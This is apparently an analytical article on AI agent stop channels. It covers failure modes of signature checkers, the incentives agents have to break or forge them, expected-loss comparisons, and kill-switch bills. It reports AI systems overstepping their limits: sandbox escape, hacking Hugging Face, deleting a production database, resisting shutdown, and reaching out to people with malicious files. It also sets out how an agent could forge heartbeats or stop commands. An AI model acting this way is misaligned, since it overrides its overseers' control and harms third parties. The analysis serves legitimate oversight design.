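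The incident does not show that agents will refuse or forge a stop command. There was no monitor to raise an alarm, so there was probably no timely command for them to refuse. The incident also does not help in choosing between the four responses to a broken checker, because the protection was missing rather than broken.

Operators who stop an agent may also have to find and close accounts it left behind. Scientific American reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents acted outside the intended scope 19 times in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The agents contacted real people with malicious files and left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. The institute had deliberately given them internet access, so they had not escaped from their sandboxes.

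### A failure that the AI can cause

A failure that the AI can cause is not a random fault, because it is most likely to happen when people need the channel. Suppose that the signature checker is down 1% of the time. If all its faults are accidental, it will also be down in about 1% of the cases in which an agent misbehaves. If misbehaving agents first try to break the checker and succeed one time in five, it will be down in about 21% of those cases. (Any estimate of the cost of an unprotected channel has to allow for this.)

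Whether an agent has a reason to break the checker depends on its goal and on the response that engineers have chosen.

| Response to a broken checker | Agent that does better if it keeps running | Agent that does better if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Close and run | Can escape stop commands by breaking the checker | Has no reason to break it |
| Close and halt | Has a reason to keep the checker working, or to make it appear to work | Can halt itself by breaking the checker |
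| Open fallback | Can break the checker and then forge approvals | Can break the checker and then forge a stop |
| Stop-only fallback | Gains little, unless it can also block stops | Can break the checker and then forge a stop |

Close and run is the most dangerous response when an agent does better by continuing, because the agent then gains by breaking the checker. Open fallback is also dangerous, because a forged approval could give the agent new permissions. Under the other two responses, the most harm an agent can do by breaking the checker alone is to stop its own work or that of other agents.

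Close and halt even gives an ordinary agent a reason to meet the third condition for corrigibility. If the agent will lose its tools when the checker stays broken, it has a reason to report the fault early. But forging the heartbeats that keep the gate open would also let it keep its tools, so it has a reason to do that instead if forging is easier. Engineers therefore have to keep the gate, its timer and the heartbeat key out of the agent's reach, as Guillotine does with its dedicated wiring.

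The timing of a failure is also evidence about its cause. If the checker fails and a monitor reports twenty minutes later that 300 agents are deleting customer records, the operators should suspect the agents as well as the disk. They should keep those agents halted until they know what broke the checker, and investigate with tools and records that the agents could not have changed.

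## What do laws, bills and standards require of a shutdown channel?

Companies that run AI agents mostly decide for themselves what a stop channel does when the component that verifies stop orders fails. Lawmakers have begun to propose rules, and four points matter in each text: whether a stop mechanism is required, who may order a stop, how the recipient can verify the order, and what must happen if the mechanism fails. The most detailed US bill covers at length who may order a stop but not how to authenticate the order, and its only rule on failure is a grace period for repairs.

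### Bills, a statute and a catalogue

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The bill, by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. On 16 September, Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance the bill, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The Senate did not vote on the bill itself.

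The Stop Rogue AI Act, by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would direct NIST to write standards for finding, verifying and controlling AI agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) expected the bill to be introduced on 3 September, and the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) announced its introduction on 9 September. But a week later, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills not yet formally introduced.

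In mid-September, Congress had no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill or two other AI proposals (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The House was about to recess until after the November elections, and WLRN considered action before then unlikely.

The EU's AI Act is already law. Its duties for high-risk AI systems include automatic record-keeping (Article 12), human oversight (Article 14), and robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

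US agencies and other organisations choose security controls from a catalogue published by NIST. The catalogue isn't specific to AI, but several of its controls, including the one on audit logging failures, deal with what a system should do when part of it breaks.

| Text | Must a stop exist? | Who may order it? | How must the order be authenticated? | What if the mechanism fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
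| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, at the largest AI companies | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security through the company | No rule | No fallback required; a defect fixed within 30 days of discovery is not a violation |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, as its sponsors summarise it | NIST would write guidance on revoking an agent's access | The organisation whose network the agent uses | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
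| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems, as appropriate and proportionate | People assigned to oversee the system | No specific rule; a general duty to resist unauthorised interference | No specific rule; backup or fail-safe plans are optional |
| NIST catalogue | No rule specific to AI | The organisation decides | General controls on identity and authenticity | The organisation chooses a state or procedure in advance |

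### Which systems would need a stop?

The AI Kill Switch Act covers an AI system if its development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems that a company provides only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

A company that only uses 10,000 agents in its data centre would therefore not be covered, but the supplier of the underlying model might be. Covering the supplier could still help the data centre, because the supplier could stop the model from producing output (inference) without sending a command through the data centre's broken checker. The agents could then not plan further actions, but a deletion script that an agent had already started on the database server would keep running.

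Read literally, the revenue test excludes a model that has not been on sale long enough to earn $500 million in a previous calendar year, so the newest model could be outside the law during its first months of use. Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could close this gap by rule.

Reps Lieu and Moran's bill would require covered companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider several milder measures when writing the rules, including slowing the system down and moving work that depends on the AI to a backup system or an earlier version. The Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) instead describes slowing as a required ability.

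The EU AI Act's stop requirement depends on how a system is used rather than its size. It covers high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications and assessing people's credit. Agents that write code, answer customers or reconcile accounts would mostly fall outside it, however powerful the underlying model. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". That wording suits systems that are dangerous to stop abruptly, although the Act leaves the provider to work out what the safe state is.

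### Who may give the order?

Kennedy would leave the switch with the company that develops the AI. Lieu and Moran would leave the physical means with the company too, but give the government the power to order their use. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, Homeland Security would have no button of its own and no direct access to a company's servers. An emergency order would proceed as follows:

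1. The Secretary consults the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the incident.
3. As soon as practicable, the company carries out the order, preserves the model and its operating records, notifies users where possible, and confirms to the Secretary that it has complied.
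4. Officials verify this by audit, operating data, on-site inspection or other forensic review.

Covered incidents include unintended conduct by the AI that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. They also include events that may do no immediate harm, such as an AI hiding its actions from a monitor, obtaining its own model weights without permission, or subverting a shutdown mechanism.

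A company that defied an order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and would have to comply in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

This process is too slow to be the main emergency stop. A company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. In that time, the 300 agents deleting customer records would complete 6.48 million actions. The Secretary could act sooner on other information, but would still have to consult two officials and reach a formal determination. The power is more useful against a company that could stop its AI but refuses to. A fast stop would still depend on the company's own operators.

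The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced in July, would give powers to another department. According to WLRN, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could therefore act before an incident occurred. If Congress passed both bills, a company could receive orders from two departments and would need to know whether one could permit what the other had forbidden.

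The AI Kill Switch Act has no procedure for lifting an order after an incident is over, apart from the company's request for reconsideration and its right to go to court. It doesn't specify who may approve a restart, what evidence they need, or whether the order expires. This is a serious omission because a false release can do more lasting harm than a false stop.

### How does the company know the order is real?

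A government order must pass from Homeland Security to the company, and then from the company to the AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no authentication requirement for either link.

An impostor could exploit the link between the department and the company. Staff who receive an urgent order, with a possible penalty of $20 million a day and no right to wait for an appeal, have a strong reason to obey before checking it. The duty to confirm compliance would help expose the forgery, because Homeland Security would receive confirmation of an order it had never given, but only after the shutdown. A satellite's report of a forged fallback request also exposes the forgery, but it is sent while there is still time to cancel.

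The determination and consultation will usually take hours at least, so a strict check on this link, such as a call back to a known number or a signature from a second official, would add little delay. If the signature system failed, officials could deliver the order in person. A fallback that accepts unchecked stops is easier to justify on the link from the company to its agents, where there is far less time to spare.

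Authentication also affects what counts as an incident. The bill's definition includes sabotage of, or interference with, a "lawful instruction" to shut down. Ignoring a forged stop would presumably not meet this definition, but ignoring a genuine one because the AI could not verify the sender might. Some current models often do this when stop requests arrive as unsigned text. The company would then have to explain whether its AI had resisted the order or had only been unable to verify it.

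The Stop Rogue AI Act mainly addresses a different identity problem. Its standards would help organisations inventory the agents on their networks and verify who built and operates each one. According to the Office of Josh Gottheimer, GoDaddy supports the bill and wants common standards for identifying an agent, finding out who is responsible for it and checking its credentials. An operator needs this information to send a stop to the right place, especially if an employee or vendor started the agent without telling anyone. It does not help the agent's gate check that a stop came from the operator. NIST could cover both problems in the standards, since the sponsors want organisations to be able to revoke an agent's access "at any time".

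Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. A forged stop command would arguably be such an attempt. A provider could therefore face conflicting duties when the signature checker fails, because Article 14 favours accepting a stop command that may come from the overseer, while Article 15 favours rejecting one that may come from an outsider. The Act doesn't rank these duties. A separate physical switch would satisfy both better than setting the channel to accept or reject every stop command.

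### What if the stop itself is broken?

The provision of the AI Kill Switch Act that comes closest to a rule on failure excuses a technical defect that puts a company in breach, if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Some allowance is reasonable, since certificates expire and disks fail at well-run companies too. But 30 days is a long time for a stop channel to be out of service. If nobody had another way to halt them, the 300 agents would complete nearly 13 million actions in that time.

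The 30-day repair period starts when a company discovers the defect, and the bill does not require companies to test their switches. Suppose a stop mechanism breaks in January and nobody notices until an operator needs it in December. If the company repairs it within 30 days of noticing, it appears to have committed no violation, even though its AI had no working stop for most of the year. A company that tests monthly finds more defects and faces a 30-day deadline for each. The rules that Homeland Security must write could correct this by requiring regular tests and a second means of stopping the AI whenever the main one is under repair.

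It is also unclear whether a broken channel could by itself justify an emergency order. The definition that covers interference with a shutdown instruction doesn't specify who has to interfere, so an intruder who blocked the operator's stop command could cause a covered incident even if the AI had done nothing wrong. A failed disk in the signature checker is a harder case, because "interference" suggests that somebody or something acted. In either case, the Secretary's order would go to a company whose own stop command was not working.

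Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A provider could comply with a spare checker, a power switch or a system that halts when its checker fails. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but does not specify whether a system should keep working if its recorder fails.

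NIST's controls call more directly for an organisation to decide in advance what its system should do, but they leave the choice open. Under the control on failing in a known state, the organisation lists types of failure, the state the system should enter after each one, and the information it must preserve. Under the safe mode control, it defines the conditions that trigger a restricted mode and the restrictions that apply. The control on fail-safe procedures covers lost communications, and the procedures can range from alerting an operator to shutting down processes or doing nothing.

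An organisation could document "close and halt" under these controls, and probably "close and run" too. The catalogue's fail-secure control is narrower and requires that the system not become insecure when a boundary protection device, such as a firewall or gateway, fails. An auditor who counted the signature checker as a boundary device would reject an open fallback and might also object to a stop-only one. The organisation would then have to show that an unsigned message could only restrict the agents, which is another reason to keep the list of accepted commands short.

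### Objections to mandated switches

Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology before it imposes broad requirements, and that an open-ended mandate could apply to search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of prescriptions. Instead of a mandate, he proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI.

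Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. He called his bill imperfect but necessary and argued that lawmakers would otherwise never deal with the issue, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. This is a reason to act soon, not a response to the complaint about scope.

The AI Kill Switch Act addresses that complaint better because its thresholds exclude small developers. But a doctor whose prescription software runs on one of the largest models would still lose that software if the model were shut down. The bill directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the possibility of switching to a backup. Whether a hospital had a backup would depend on the rules and on the hospital.

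Security specialists also object that a switch gives attackers a target. Both kill switch bills leave the switch with each company, which avoids a single government control that could halt every AI system at once. But a forged government order could still halt the systems of any company that believed it.

A company might also keep its promise to stop a system without a law requiring it. Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act cite the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that safety planning cannot rely only on developers' voluntary commitments, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Lieu argued on CNBC in August that Congress should pass the bill this year because advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

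However, the bill might not allow the Secretary to issue an order if the break-in were repeated. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes the model involved as a pre-release system that escaped its testing sandbox, and the bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". A pre-release model would also have earned nothing in the previous year. The published draft of the bill is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack, which may explain the mismatch.

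Lieu and Moran could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an agent on another company's servers has left that environment. This argument is plausible, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing penalties of $20 million a day would contest the argument. An amendment that counted any action outside the test environment as an incident would settle the point.

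Even then, someone would have to notice the escape before ordering a stop, and nothing was monitoring the model that reached Hugging Face. The Stop Rogue AI Act would address this more directly with standards for real-time monitoring, but its sponsors describe binding duties only for federal agencies and contractors. For other companies, the standards would be guidance.

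## How does the risk of an unprotected channel compare with the risk of losing control?

Current rules largely let the company decide how to respond to a broken signature checker. It has to weigh the risk of an intruder using the channel against the risk of being unable to stop the agents. The simplest way to compare the four responses is by expected loss, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

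### One outage, four expected losses

Take one outage of the data centre's only signature checker, from the moment it fails until engineers repair it. The comparison needs seven quantities:

- p is the chance that the operators need to stop agents during the outage.
- L is the loss if they need to and can't.
- q is the chance that an intruder sends a forged command.
- S is the loss from a forged stop.
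- R is the loss from a forged release.
- b is the chance that a genuine stop fails to arrive on a channel that would have accepted it.
- H is the cost of halting all 10,000 agents until the repair.

Suppose first that the cause is a bad disk. With figures invented for illustration, p is 0.1%, L and R are $1 billion each, q is 2%, S is $5 million, b is 10% and H is $2 million, or $200 per agent. A forged stop costs more than a planned halt because it can interrupt agents mid-task and someone has to investigate it.

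Now suppose an intruder broke the checker on purpose, probably to send his own commands or to protect agents that are about to misbehave. He may also be able to block messages. Let p rise to 5%, and q and b to 50% each, while the four costs stay the same.

| Response | Expected loss | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close and run | pL | $1 million | $50 million |
| Close and halt | H | $2 million | $2 million |
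| Open fallback | qR + pbL | $20.1 million | $525 million |
| Stop-only fallback | qS + pbL | $0.2 million | $27.5 million |

Stop-only fallback causes the smallest loss in an accident, and halting causes the smallest in an attack. The loss from halting is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on whether anyone needs, forges or blocks a stop.

Open fallback is the worst response in both cases, almost entirely because of forged releases. Its one advantage over stop-only fallback, which the calculation leaves out, is that genuine approvals and restarts don't have to wait for the repair. In the accident, open fallback would be the better choice only if that wait cost the company more than $19.9 million.

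### Accident or attack?

When the checker fails, nobody yet knows which column applies. Let a be the chance that the failure is an attack. The expected loss from stop-only fallback, in millions of dollars, is then

0.2 × (1 − a) + 27.5 × a = 0.2 + 27.3a,

which reaches the $2 million cost of halting when a is about 6.6%. Above that, the company should halt its agents. This is a low bar for a drastic response. Ma and Forzani, who propose slowing chips down instead, describe a full-chip shutdown as suited to a threat that is certain and severe. On these figures, halting the agents is worth its cost even when the chance of an accident is more than 90%.

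The operators' estimate of a can change quickly. Suppose that 2% of checker failures are attacks, so that stop-only fallback is the right response at first. Then comes the monitor's report that 300 agents are deleting customer records. An incident like this is 50 times as likely in an attack as in an accident (5% against 0.1%), so the chance of an attack rises to

0.02 × 0.05 / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 51%.

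An unsigned restart command that no operator sent would raise it from 2% to about 34%. In either case, the company should switch from stop-only fallback to halting everything. After the monitor's report, halting everything would be right even if the cause were a bad disk, because the operators would then know they need a stop, and a channel that loses one stop in ten carries an expected loss of $100 million.

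The order to halt should travel over a separate wire to the gates, or each gate should have a dead-man's switch, in case the intruder is blocking the usual channel.

The response a company chooses also affects how often people attack it. If the data centre always halts when its checker fails, anyone who can break the checker once a week can cost the company $104 million a year. Stop-only fallback would do little to prevent this, because the attacker could break the checker and then forge a stop. The remedy is to make the checker harder to break.

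### When the ranking changes

The 6.6% threshold depends far more on some of the invented figures than on others. Each row of the table below changes only the figures it lists.

| Change | Best response to an accident | Best response to an attack | Halting is best if the chance of an attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stop-only fallback | Close and halt | 6.6% |
| An attacker blocks 10% of stops instead of 50% | Stop-only fallback | Close and halt | 25% |
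| An attacker blocks 90% of stops | Stop-only fallback | Close and halt | 3.8% |
| L is $100 million | Close and run, narrowly | Close and halt | 39% |
| L is $10 billion | Stop-only fallback | Close and halt | 0.4% |
| L is $100 billion | Close and halt | Close and halt | 0% |
| S is $60 million | Close and run | Close and halt | 2% |
| S and H are both $100 million | Close and run | Close and run | Never |

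The comparison depends most on L, the loss from failing to stop the agents. When L is $100 million, the damage threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act, "close and run" and "stop-only fallback" cost nearly the same in an accident. Once L exceeds about $19 billion, halting is the best response even to a known disk fault.

A forged stop could cost $60 million if it interrupted the agents during a large run of payments, which a planned halt would let them finish. In an accident, obeying unsigned stops would then cost more than rejecting them, as it would whenever S, the cost of a forged stop, exceeds $45 million.

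If halting is dangerous, H and S rise together, because a forged stop puts the system into the same dangerous state as a halt the company chose. When each is $100 million, close and run has the lowest expected loss in both cases. This agrees with the earlier rule that a system with no safe state should reject unverified remote stop commands. But close and run still has an expected loss of $50 million in an attack, so it is only the least bad response.

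If a forged stop and a planned halt cost the same, stop-only fallback can be the best of the four responses only when b + q is less than 1. This means a genuine stop must be more likely to arrive when the operators need one than a forged stop is to arrive. In the accident, b + q is 0.12, and stop-only fallback is best for any halting cost between about $0.1 million and $45 million. In the attack, b + q is 1, so a stop command is equally likely to arrive whether or not the operators need one, and obeying it is no better than halting at random.

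Adding a second way to stop the agents changes the figures more than the choice of fallback does. If the operators can also cut the power by hand, and fail to do so in time only 5% of the time, every expected loss from a missing stop falls to a twentieth of its earlier value. In an attack, the expected loss is then $2.5 million for close and run and $3.75 million for stop-only fallback, against $2 million for halting. In an accident, both responses that keep the agents running cost about $0.1 million or less. Only open fallback remains disastrous, because a forged release may have done its harm before anyone reaches the switch. These figures hold only if the attacker has not disabled the switch and somebody notices the agents' behaviour before the damage is complete.

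### Losses that nobody can undo

Expected loss is a good guide to risks that recur often and that a company can survive. The $0.2 million expected loss for stop-only fallback in an accident averages very unequal outcomes: usually nothing happens, but there is a 2% chance of losing $5 million and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 billion. A company worth $500 million would not survive the $1 billion loss, so the average is a poor guide to its risk.

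Such a company also has a reason to take too much risk, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose that agents it failed to stop would do $10 billion of harm, mostly to other people. If the company counted only the $500 million it owns, it would halt when the chance of an attack exceeded about 12%. It should count the whole $10 billion and halt when the chance exceeds 0.4%. Insurance requirements or penalties could narrow this gap.

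Small chances of an irreversible loss also add up. Under stop-only fallback, each attack carries a 2.5% chance that the operators need to stop the system and the stop command doesn't arrive. After 28 attacks, the chance that this has happened at least once is more than half.

Some people think the loss, L, has no upper limit. Barnett and Scher, who think the current course of AI development will probably lead to human extinction, warn that if the world uses its Off Switch too late, "humanity loses". If L is infinite, any chance of needing a stop makes the expected loss infinite under every response except halting.

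That argument would also forbid the company from ever running the agents, because a stop command can fail even when the checker is working. Barnett and Scher would accept something close to that conclusion for the most advanced AI development, but few people would accept it for agents that reconcile accounts.

Halting can fail too. In the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen says that an agent consists of a language model and a harness, the small program that feeds the model its instructions and carries out its replies. If someone shuts down the model, the harness can switch to another company's. Nguyen thinks the only certain way to stop a harness that could be anywhere on the internet is to shut down the internet. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says in the same article that stopping an AI in a single building could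 be as simple as pulling a plug. So the more widely agents have spread, the more disruptive halting them is and the more likely it is to fail.

If halting has any chance of failing and L is infinite, all four expected losses are infinite and can't be ranked. Comparing the probabilities of the irreversible loss avoids this problem. In the attack, that probability is about 51% under open fallback, 5% under close and run and 2.5% under stop-only fallback. If one halt in ten fails, it is 0.5% under close and halt. This comparison favours halting without assigning a value to extinction, though it ignores the downsides of halting.

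A worst-case rule ignores probabilities and selects the response whose worst outcome is least bad. If the halt works, halting loses at most $2 million, while the worst outcome of every other response is a loss of at least $1 billion, so the rule always favours halting. It would require halting the data centre for a disk fault, at ten times the expected cost of stop-only fallback. It would also require halting the system for which a halt costs $100 million, although close and run has the lower expected loss there. The result also depends on which outcomes are listed. If halting a hospital's system could kill patients, the worst outcome of a halt is deaths rather than a financial loss.

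A milder rule compares the cost of each response with that of the best response to the same cause. In an accident, halting costs $1.8 million more than stop-only fallback. In an attack, stop-only fallback costs $25.5 million more than halting, and close and run costs $48 million more than halting. A company that wanted to limit the most it could lose by choosing the wrong response would therefore halt. This rule is reasonable for operators who cannot estimate the chance of an attack, provided that halting is cheap and safe.

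### Which danger do people think is greater?

Much of the public argument is about switches larger than the data centre's stop channel, such as Barnett and Scher's worldwide Off Switch and the kill switches that a law might require of AI companies. The reasons on each side are still relevant to the fallback because they concern the same quantities.

Barnett and Scher think losing control is the greater danger because they expect powerful AI to have goals that nobody intended. They also expect AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in less than a decade, and doubt that defensive technology could contain the result. They list the right balance between false alarms and missed alarms as an open question, and ask how to protect an Off Switch against human hackers and against a misaligned AI that uses it to shut down other AI systems.

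In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) makes the case from smaller incidents. He argues that the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was only trying to pass a test, which he finds more worrying than malice. He also cites an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April and afterwards said it had violated every principle it had been given. Lieu compares kill switches to brakes and to the remote erasure of a stolen iPhone. NVIDIA rejects the iPhone comparison because the phone's owner controls that feature.

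CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* calls a mandatory kill switch a backdoor and predicts that defenders will fail to protect it more often than not. It argues that AI agents are becoming part of banking, power grids and water systems, so a switch that can turn them off is a weakness in all of these. The piece objects that the bill undermines availability, meaning the availability of the AI service, not of the stop command. A switch that makes the stop command more available necessarily puts the availability of the service at some risk.

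Lawyers and technologists say in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) that the bill rests on science fiction and would create new risks to critical infrastructure without solving the problem that worries its supporters. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a more practical objection in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion, and considers misuse or unforeseen problems "far more likely". He also worries that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety.

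None of these writers uses the notation of the expected-loss calculation, but most of their claims translate into it.

| Quantity | Those who fear losing control more | Those who fear an exploitable switch more |
|---|---|---|
| p, the chance of needing a stop | Already real, and rising as AI improves | Low for the scenarios behind the bill |
| L, the loss without one | Up to human extinction | A security problem for testing and better design to reduce |
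| q, the chance of a forged command | Hardening the switch can reduce it | High, because attackers will look for the switch |
| S, the loss from a forged stop | Limited, if the response starts with mild restrictions | High, because essential services depend on AI |
| b, the chance that a genuine stop fails | Low, if companies prepare in advance | High, because the order would come too late |

The dispute between accepting unsigned stops and rejecting everything comes down to one comparison. Accepting them is better if

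p × (1 − b) × L > q × S.

The left side is the loss that working stops prevent, and the right side is the loss that forged stops cause. Thierer's doubt about speed is a strong objection because it concerns b. If b is close to 1, the left side is close to zero however large p is, and the switch brings risk with almost no benefit. But he is discussing government orders. A company's own operators can act much faster, so his objection is weaker against their stop channel.

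For those who fear extinction, L is far larger than the other terms. Suppose a forged stop would do $1 billion of damage to a country's power and water systems and has a 2% chance of occurring, making the right side $20 million. At an assumed value of $1 million per life, the death of 8 billion people is a loss of $8,000 trillion. With b at 10%, accepting unsigned stops would be justified if the chance of needing one to prevent extinction exceeded about one in 360 million. Nobody can estimate such a small probability with any confidence. Critics can fairly object that this argument would justify almost any precaution, though supporters can reply that no one has shown the probability to be smaller.

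The two sides also assume different periods of exposure. Attackers can target a legally required kill switch all year, whereas a fallback accepts unsigned commands only while the checker is down, which was about 0.1% of the time in the earlier example with two checkers. The critics' estimate of q is therefore probably too high for a fallback, unless attackers can easily take the checkers down.

### A genuine order that went too far

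Both sides can cite a real shutdown from June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown of both models, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The article summarises a piece by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent rules for using it.

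Lieu concludes that the government needs milder options and a set procedure, because its only choices were inaction and a shutdown "felt around the world". Someone who shares Thierer's fear of misuse could cite the same episode as evidence that a power to stop AI will reach further than anyone intended.

The order was also genuine, so a signature check would have accepted it. The calculation counts only forged stops. A complete one would add mistaken or excessive orders from people with the authority to give them. These are equally possible whether or not the checker works, so they hardly affect the choice of fallback, but they strengthen the general case for stop commands that restrict an AI system in stages.

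### Which figures have data behind them?

The cost of halting is the easiest of the seven quantities to measure. A company can work it out from its own past outages, or by deliberately halting a small group of agents. The cost to its customers is harder to estimate. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio and Darren Guccione of Keeper Security both discuss it in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, but neither gives a figure. Barlet warns that the sudden loss of a model could disrupt businesses' work overnight, and Guccione says that smaller companies are more exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few models.

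For forged stops, the attack on Viasat's modems is useful for estimating S but of little use for q, because one successful attack isn't enough to work out how many outages pass without an attack. A company could estimate b for accidental faults by sending harmless test commands, but it would not learn from them what a determined attacker could block.

Experiments on shutdown resistance and the incidents that Lieu cites show that p is above zero, but they don't measure how often 10,000 working agents would need an emergency stop. The invented figure of 0.1% is more optimistic than it looks, because if the agents misbehave independently, it gives each only a one in ten million chance of needing a stop during an outage. If that chance were one in 500,000, p would be about 2%, and halting would be the best response even to an accident. However, L is a loss of $1 billion, and most misbehaviour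 will do far less damage. Counting minor faults in p without lowering L would exaggerate the case for halting.

Even the error rates of detectors are often unknown. Ansari notes that no published study gives the false positive rate for detecting AI training from a site's electricity use, which is a simpler task than telling whether an agent needs stopping.

There is better data on public opinion than on any of these quantities, but polls don't estimate p or L. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. Lieu cites polling in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. These figures may help a bill pass, but a voter can support a kill switch without having considered who might forge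 the order to use it.
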